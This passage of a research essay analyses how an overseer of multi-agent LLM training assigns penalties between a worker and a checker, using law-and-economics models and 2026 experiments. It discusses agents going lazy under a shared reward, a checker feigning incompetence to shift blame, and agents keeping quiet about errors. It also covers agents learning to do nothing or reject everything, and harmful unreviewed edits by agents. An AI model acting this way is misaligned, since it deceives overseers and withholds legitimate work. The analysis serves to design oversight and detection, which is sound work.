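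Shavell's models fit less well when the roles share weights, because a penalty meant for one role also changes the others. Suppose the overseer penalizes the checker in Case A until it always tests, and the change to the shared weights also makes the worker rehearse half the time. The average total cost is then 5.2, even though the overseer penalized the correct agent and that agent responded as intended. Because rehearsal costs 6 units, training will push the worker to rehearse less, but that correction also changes the shared weights and may weaken the checker's testing.

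Sharing weights also affects how strongly each role learns. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of teams with either one set of adjustable weights for all roles or one set per type of role. The roles that wrote solutions learned slowly under shared weights. The training averaged over the tokens in each output, so each token in a 100-token verdict counted a hundred times as much as each token in a 10,000-token solution. Roles with short outputs therefore had disproportionate influence on the shared weights. A checker that replies "approve" or "reject" would have the same advantage, so an overseer that gave both agents equal penalties would unintentionally correct them unequally.

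When Zeng and colleagues adjusted the weighting, the shared model learned as fast as the separate ones and reached similar peaks. With separate weights, though, accuracy could decline after its peak in teams where several copies of a role worked in parallel. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) found that in a team of a searcher and a writer, shared weights did slightly better early in training, but separate weights then overtook them and kept pulling ahead. This was probably because the two jobs interfered with each other less.

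One of the agent teams in Zeng and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the worker and the checker. A generator answers a mathematics problem, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back. Both received the same reward for a correct final answer. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next try. But the pair rarely corrected a finished answer that was wrong. In the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that returned every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, so here too simple software could replace much of the training.

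An overseer can look for spillover by penalizing only the checker and comparing how often the worker rehearses before and after. It can also stop spillover by letting only one role learn. According to Zeng and colleagues, Moonshot froze the sub-agents of Kimi K2.5 during training, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved the credit. With the sub-agents frozen, only the orchestrating agent can respond to a penalty, even if a sub-agent could have prevented the harm more easily.

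### Causal credit has had the wrong opponent

These experiments compare causal credit with a shared reward, and none of them varies the resources a precaution requires. In the mathematics teams, checking an answer uses only tokens, so no agent can prevent errors more easily than another in any way that could affect training. The wider literature offers little more. Of the 56 main methods Zhang counts for assigning credit in language-model training up to July 2026, only four are for teams of agents.

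A rule close to the causer rule has done reasonably well in simulations of large networks. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, estimates each agent's responsibility for violations with a version of the Shapley value, then changes the rewards or behaviour of the agents that score highest. This lowered the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the 324 settings tested, with a median reduction of 11.9%. The baseline was ordinary training without these corrections, so the results don't show whether correcting the agents best placed to stop the violations would have worked better or worse.

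No published experiment appears to compare causal credit with an avoider rule while holding everything else fixed. The closest is the RECON robot test by Rustagi and Saisubramanian, but the robots that caused the side effects there were also the ones that could prevent them. CARGO, from Teng and colleagues, uses both kinds of measure together, so it doesn't test one against the other.

### An experiment that would compare the rules

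The worker and the checker would be suitable for a test. A researcher would give them a copy of a database, plant errors in 10% of the changes, and set how much each precaution costs and how many errors it catches. The researcher would change only the rule for assigning penalties and keep the learning algorithm, starting models and number of tasks fixed.

The choice of costs matters a lot. With the harm and catch rates used so far, agents that respond perfectly to their incentives would produce these total costs per task.

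| What the overseer does | Worker 6, checker 1 | Worker 1, checker 6 | Both 1 | Worker 7, checker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both agents the team's full result | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 7 or 9 |
| Gives each agent its difference reward on every task | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 7 or 9 |
| Causer rule: penalizes the worker 100 after harm | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Avoider rule: penalizes the agent with the cheaper precaution 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
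| Penalizes one agent at random 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Penalizes each agent that omitted a worthwhile precaution 100 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 7 |

The first column is Case A, where the causer and avoider rules should differ most. In the second, both rules penalize the worker, so a difference between their results would point to a mistake in the experiment. The third is Case B.

The last column is included because Case A alone can't show whether the avoider rule works better than penalizing an agent at random. The two do equally well there, since testing costs so little that even half the usual penalty is enough to make the checker do it. With costs of 7 and 5, a random penalty gets neither agent to act, and the total cost rises to 10.

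The last column also shows where the avoider rule could beat a shared reward. Once either agent takes care, the other has no reason to, so a team with a shared reward can get stuck with the worker rehearsing, for a total of 9. The difference reward has the same weakness, while a penalty aimed at the checker leads to a total of 7.

In terms of these incentives, a shared reward otherwise does as well as any rule in the table. Its weakness is noise, which doesn't appear in a table of final outcomes. The researcher should therefore record how quickly total cost falls during training as well as its final level, and should repeat the experiment with several bystander agents in the team, because a shared reward penalizes them too.

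The team needs a reward for good changes that go through, and the starting models should already take each precaution some of the time. Otherwise, the checker may learn to reject everything instead of testing. The researcher should run every rule with separate weights and again with shared ones, using at least eight matched training runs, as FLARE did.

A researcher who counted disasters would need about 2,600 test tasks for each rule to distinguish a total cost of 3 from one of 2.4. A quicker method would be to record how often each agent takes its precaution, then calculate the expected harm from those frequencies and the catch rates, which the researcher has set.

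The overseer in this experiment knows the true costs, which favours the avoider rule. A further version should give it estimates that are sometimes wrong. If rehearsing costs the worker 7 and testing costs the checker 5, the checker will test only if the overseer penalises it after more than 62.5% of harms, compared with 12.5% in Case A. The causer rule requires even more accuracy at these costs, because the worker will rehearse only if the overseer penalises it after more than 87.5% of harms.

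## Moral hazard when the capable agent takes the blame

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the consequences. Under an avoider rule, which penalizes the agent that can most easily prevent the harm, the agent that caused it may become less careful. The penalized agent may also benefit from seeming bad at prevention, because it is penalized for being good at it.

Even Case A has this problem. The avoider rule penalizes only the checker in that case, and the worker is right to skip rehearsal, which would cost 6 units. But the 10% rate of bad changes presumably depends on the worker taking ordinary care. Suppose that care costs 0.5 units per change, and that without it the rate doubles to 20%. A worker that loses nothing from harm will stop taking care. With the checker's tests still catching 80% of bad changes, the team loses another 2 units per change to harm and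 saves only 0.5.

### Why splitting the penalty doesn't work

Splitting the penalty between both agents doesn't solve the problem in Case B, where both should take care. Suppose each bears half of any harm. If one agent already takes care, the other can lower expected harm from 2 to 0.4 by taking care too. This would reduce its own share by 0.8, but its precaution costs 1, so it takes none. With only one agent taking care, the total cost is 3 instead of 2.4.

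Unequal shares don't help. An agent takes care only if its share of the 1.6 units saved exceeds 1 unit, so it must bear more than 62.5% of the harm. The two agents can't both bear that much, because their shares would total more than 100%.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) proved a general version of this. If the members' shares always add up to the team's output, no way of dividing it gives every member the right incentive. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, fills in the proof. Each member's pay sⱼ(x) depends only on the team's output x, and the payments add up to x. Effort is at its best level when a little more of it would add exactly as much to output as it costs the member.

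Now suppose one member slackens slightly, so that output falls by a small amount ε. Near the best level, the slacker saves about ε in effort, so its pay must fall by at least that much to deter it. But an overseer who sees only the total can't tell who slackened, and has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them:

total cut needed ≈ n × ε, total cut available = ε

When the members of a team split a penalty equally, each bears only part of it, and that part shrinks as the team grows. This is why ten checkers that split a penalty equally had no reason to test.

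The theorem assumes that effort varies smoothly. If a precaution is yes-or-no, a split penalty can work when the precaution takes little enough effort. Half shares give the right answer in Case A because the checker's precaution takes 1 unit of effort and lowers its penalty by 4, while the worker's takes 6 and lowers its penalty by less than that. Rasmusen (1987) shows that the theorem doesn't generally hold when members are risk-averse, but this is little use to an overseer whose training algorithm only raises average reward.

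More information can also help. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper, allows the output to have several dimensions, so the pattern of a shortfall can reveal who caused it. In a team of n members, shares that add up can almost always work if the number of dimensions exceeds the members' total number of choices divided by n − 1. For a worker and a checker with one choice each, that means at least three separate measures of the result, while for ten such agents, two would be enough.

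The simpler solution is to let the members' shares total less than the output. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed payment if output reaches the best level and nothing if it falls short. The payment more than compensates each member for their effort, but the payments together are still less than the output. Holmström saw withholding the rest as a job for an outside principal, and suggested that this gives firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships.

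During training, the overseer is such an outsider. Its penalties go to no one, so it can charge each agent the full 100 for the same harm. In Case B, each agent then saves 1.6 in expected penalties by spending 1 on care, so both take care and the total cost is 2.4. If the penalties were forfeited deposits, 100 units would be left after compensating the victim. Whoever kept that surplus would profit from harm, so it shouldn't go to anyone who can influence the agents or the verdict.

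### One agent leaving the work to another

Under a shared reward, each agent receives the whole team's result, so each already bears the full penalty for a failure. By Holmström's reasoning, this should give no agent a reason to reduce its effort. But in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained this way to solve mathematics problems in pairs can still stop contributing.

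In each pair, one agent plans and monitors progress, and the other does the reasoning. They take turns and receive the same reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank responses or just summarized what the planner had written.

To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the next agent would have written much the same thing without that message. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose a little and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

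| Pair of agents, 7B model | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with a shared reward | 74.4 |
| The same, with a prompt discouraging trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with the researchers' method | 78.4 |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems and means little by itself. The influence measurements are better evidence of laziness. Across seven benchmarks, a single agent trained in the ordinary way averaged 55.1. The pair trained with a shared reward, whose second agent was lazy, did worse than the single agent, with an average of 52.0. The pair trained with the researchers' method averaged 58.4.

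Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which divides each run's update by its number of turns so that long runs don't dominate. If two runs start the same way and both succeed, one after two turns and the other after six, each turn of the short run gets three times the weight of a turn in the long one. Training therefore favours replies that end the conversation sooner. Early in training, runs with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns.

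The paper also argues that the bias protects short runs when both fail, but its formula seems to imply the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number also strengthens the push away from a short failed run. The preference for brevity must therefore come mainly from successful runs.

Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The full method also rewards messages for their influence and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, the full method scored 52.3. Putting the division back lowered the score to 47.9, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3. An overseer should be careful about using the influence reward for a checker, because a false alarm also strongly influences what happens next.

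This study shows one agent leaving the work to another under a shared reward. It does not test an avoider rule, because neither agent took the blame for the other. Both also ran on the same weights, so neither was the weaker model. The claim that weak agents slacken when a capable one takes the penalty therefore still rests on the economic models. The study does show that agents can become lazy even when the incentives seem right, because of a detail of the training algorithm unrelated to blame.

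### How a capable agent can escape blame

If the overseer penalizes the checker for every harm in Case A, the checker still loses 3 units per change when it tests. Suppose it could make itself look incompetent by convincing the overseer that its tests cost more than 6. The penalties would move to the worker, which would start rehearsing. The checker would save 3 units per change, but the team's total cost would rise from 3 to 8.

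Under a negligence rule, a checker that tests is not penalized, so it gains only 1 unit by hiding its ability, the unit it would lose by testing. If the overseer also credits it 1 unit for each required test, it gains nothing by hiding.

Landes and Posner, in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), raised a related objection to making people liable for failing to rescue. Such liability falls only on people who could have helped, so it discourages people from being in a position to help. A strong swimmer might avoid crowded beaches, leaving fewer rescuers when someone got into trouble.

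How much this matters depends on people's other reasons for going to the beach. Most swimmers go to swim, and a remote risk of liability probably wouldn't keep many of them at home. A company that rents out a checking agent is more likely to react, because it can raise its fee or withdraw. An agent in training can avoid the role only if the system lets it choose, for example by bidding for tasks or passing them on.

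Liability can also discourage an agent from monitoring. Arlen (1994) makes this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* about firms liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also exposes crimes that the authorities would have missed, and the firm is then liable for those. If this added liability is large enough, the firm does better by monitoring less.

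The checker could face the same choice. Suppose the overseer notices one harm in ten by itself, but the checker's test log lets the overseer trace every harm that gets through. Without tests, harm occurs on 10% of changes and the overseer notices a tenth of it, so the checker's expected penalty is 1 unit per change. With tests, harm occurs on 2% of changes and the overseer notices all of it, so the expected penalty doubles to 2 units, even though testing prevents four-fifths of the harm.

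Arlen and Kraakman (1997) describe how American lawmakers were replacing strict liability for employees' wrongdoing with rules that reduce or remove a firm's liability if it acts to deter the wrongdoing. A similar rule for the checker would impose no penalty for harm that follows a properly logged test. A penalty of 3 for a missing log would then be enough to make the checker test, since it would lose 1 by testing and 4 by skipping the test.

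These arguments about hiding ability, avoiding the checker's role and keeping quiet are predictions, carried over from firms and bystanders to AI agents. They don't require an agent to scheme, because training strengthens whatever behavior happened to bring a smaller penalty. A checker that sometimes tests slowly or logs badly could come to do so more often. The argument about blocking too much rests instead on direct evidence that penalties can teach an agent to do nothing.

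### Penalties that teach agents to do nothing

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) study how to train agents that act in the real world, such as by phoning a bank for a customer. Their method rewards the final result, penalizes forbidden steps detected by a fixed rule, and credits the agent for completing required steps.

They removed the reward for the result and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs with only a penalty for each failed step. In all three training runs, its success rate fell to essentially zero, because the surest way to avoid failed steps is not to attempt any. When they added a credit for progress, the result became unpredictable. Two of three runs still collapsed, and the other reached a perfect score.

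Penalties worked much better with the reward in place. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents trained only on the result took 3.71 harmful actions per task, while agents that also faced penalties took 0.66. The penalized agents also took more productive actions, about 13 per task compared with 4, so they weren't avoiding harm by being passive. But both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether penalties would hold back a more capable agent.

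Li and Shi conclude that overseers should penalize "commission, never omission". If each unproductive step carries a penalty, they argue, an agent can minimize its penalties by taking no steps at all. Their conclusion would count against the avoider rule, because the checker's fault in Case A is an omission.

But the penalty that caused the collapse was for failed proof steps, which are acts. The experiment shows that penalizing anything without rewarding success is dangerous, but doesn't show that penalties for omissions are worse. The argument against penalizing omissions also concerns a lack of progress, which is a much vaguer omission than a checker's failure to run its tests.

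### Penalizing a missing check

The overseer can describe the same fault as an act by penalizing the checker for approving an untested change. Li and Shi's own rules do this by penalizing an agent for placing a call before completing a required check or for submitting a change it hasn't tested. They also credit the agent for doing the check.

A checker can still avoid the penalty by approving nothing. The table shows a checker's average gain or loss per change in Case A if testing lowers its payoff by 1, the penalty is 2, and the tests never reject a good change.

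| What the overseer does | Test, then approve if the tests pass | Approve unread | Reject unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizes approval without a test | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Penalizes any decision without a test | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Penalizes approval without a test and pays 2 for each good change that goes through | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the checker does best by rejecting everything unread. In the second row, the rule penalizes the omission itself, so the checker no longer gains by doing nothing. It could still test each change and then reject it for the same effort, so it also needs some reward for letting good changes through. With such a reward, as in the third row, either wording of the rule can work.

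The objection to penalizing omissions therefore largely doesn't apply when the precaution is required and checkable. Li and Shi's experiment on software repair partly supports this. They penalized an agent for editing code without testing it and credited it for running tests. By the end of training, it ran tests about 8 times per task in one run and 13 in the other, and untested edits fell towards zero. Some of the increase in testing is to be expected, since it was directly rewarded. The agent also never fixed a bug, so testing more didn't improve its results.

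Rewards and penalties can teach an agent a precaution only if the agent sometimes tries it. In another experiment, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write failed without an error message. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule, and every method based only on rewards and penalties failed completely. After one worked demonstration, the agent learned to do the task perfectly. A checker that never runs a particular test may need a similar demonstration.

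"Checkable" should also mean checkable by a fixed rule. When Li and Shi had the model judge its own compliance instead of using the rule, it caught every violation but raised some false alarms. Agents trained on these judgments never completed a task and committed 0.94 violations per task, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the rule.

Finally, the precaution should be part of doing the job well. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before making a change led the agent to stop making risky changes altogether. Rules that success required anyway, such as looking up a booking before changing it, did not have this effect, but they worked no better than training on the result alone, probably because the hard part was working out what the customer wanted.

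### Penalties and helpful agents

A penalty can also discourage useful cooperation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needed changes to files that the other owned, and was supposed to request them through a reviewer. When the reviewer became unavailable, the owners often made the changes themselves, which the study calls favours. Some favours broke absent teams' software, although there was always a safe way to make the same change.

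The owner can most easily prevent the harm here, since it only has to choose the safe version. The researchers tried deducting points for harmful favours and, separately, telling the agents exactly which edit had broken something. Multiplying the reported rates gives the last two columns.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Safe favours per 100 tasks |
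|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43 |
| Points deducted for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 54 |
| Told which edit caused the harm | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The deduction halved the number of harmful favours. It also reduced favours overall, but safe favours rose, so most of the lost cooperation was harmful. Some safe cooperation was lost too. In one task, an owner without the deduction had safely extended how long a single service kept its logs. With the deduction, the owner endorsed the same plan but didn't carry it out, so its teammate kept asking a reviewer who never answered.

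Information prevented harm about as well as the deduction and preserved more help. But agents facing the deduction also received feedback about harm, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. The agents weren't trained during the study. The deduction was part of their task score, so the results show how a finished model reacts to a penalty it knows about, which may differ from how it would behave after training with repeated penalties.

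The experiment also suggests that if blame drove a reviewer out of its role, the other agents might carry on without review. In one comparison, agents whose reviewer stayed available did no favours and completed 93% of the tasks that needed another agent's files. When the reviewer was unavailable, they completed 54% of these tasks and did unreviewed favours on 54%.

### Remedies and their warning signs

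The first remedy is a negligence rule, written in advance, that gives every agent a duty, including agents that are not the cheapest avoider. In Case A, the rule should cover the worker's ordinary attention as well as the checker's tests.

Choudhury and colleagues' results show how much the wording of a duty matters. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% of tasks to 61%, and about 44% of favours on tasks where harm was possible still caused harm. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended favours. The duty has to apply to the agent that takes the harmful step. A stated duty can also protect useful work when resources are short. Owners with only four turns per task did no favours until the researchers told them to help when possible, and then did them on 87% of tasks.

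The warning sign of moral hazard is that a worker's changes get worse while its record shows no breach of duty. To detect a rise in bad changes from 10% to 20% at two standard errors, the overseer would need to examine about 100 changes from before the rise and 100 from after it.

The second remedy is to give credit for taking precautions and reporting problems. Suppose the checker discovers that it approved a bad change, and an early report would limit the harm from 100 units to 30. If the penalty equals the harm, the checker receives a penalty of 30 for reporting. If the overseer would otherwise trace the harm to the checker only one time in five, the average penalty for staying silent is 20, so the checker stays silent. To encourage reporting, the overseer must set the penalty after a report below 20. But it should keep the separate penalty for skipping tests, or the checker could skip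 them and report whatever went wrong.

This remedy is failing if tests and reports multiply while harm stays the same. Li and Shi found that leaving their credits in place after agents had learned the rules could lead to bloated, over-compliant work, and in some experiments they phased the credits out. If the worker shares the credit for reports, it could also gain by making mistakes that are easy to find. The overseer should give credit only for problems it can confirm, and only to the agent that found them.

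The third remedy is to test each agent alone periodically, on a copy of the database. The worker gets tasks that no checker will review, and the checker gets changes with planted errors. A worker that makes fewer mistakes alone than in the team is probably relying on the checker. A checker that catches a smaller share of planted errors in a formal test than in its ordinary work may be hiding its ability. If its catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, about 40 planted errors in each setting would be enough to show the drop.

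A poor score isn't always deliberate, because an agent trained in a team may struggle in an unfamiliar test setting. The overseer can allow for this by comparing each agent's score with its earlier ones. It should also reward good scores, and avoid moving the penalty to a teammate as soon as a score drops, since the checker could then escape the penalty by doing badly.
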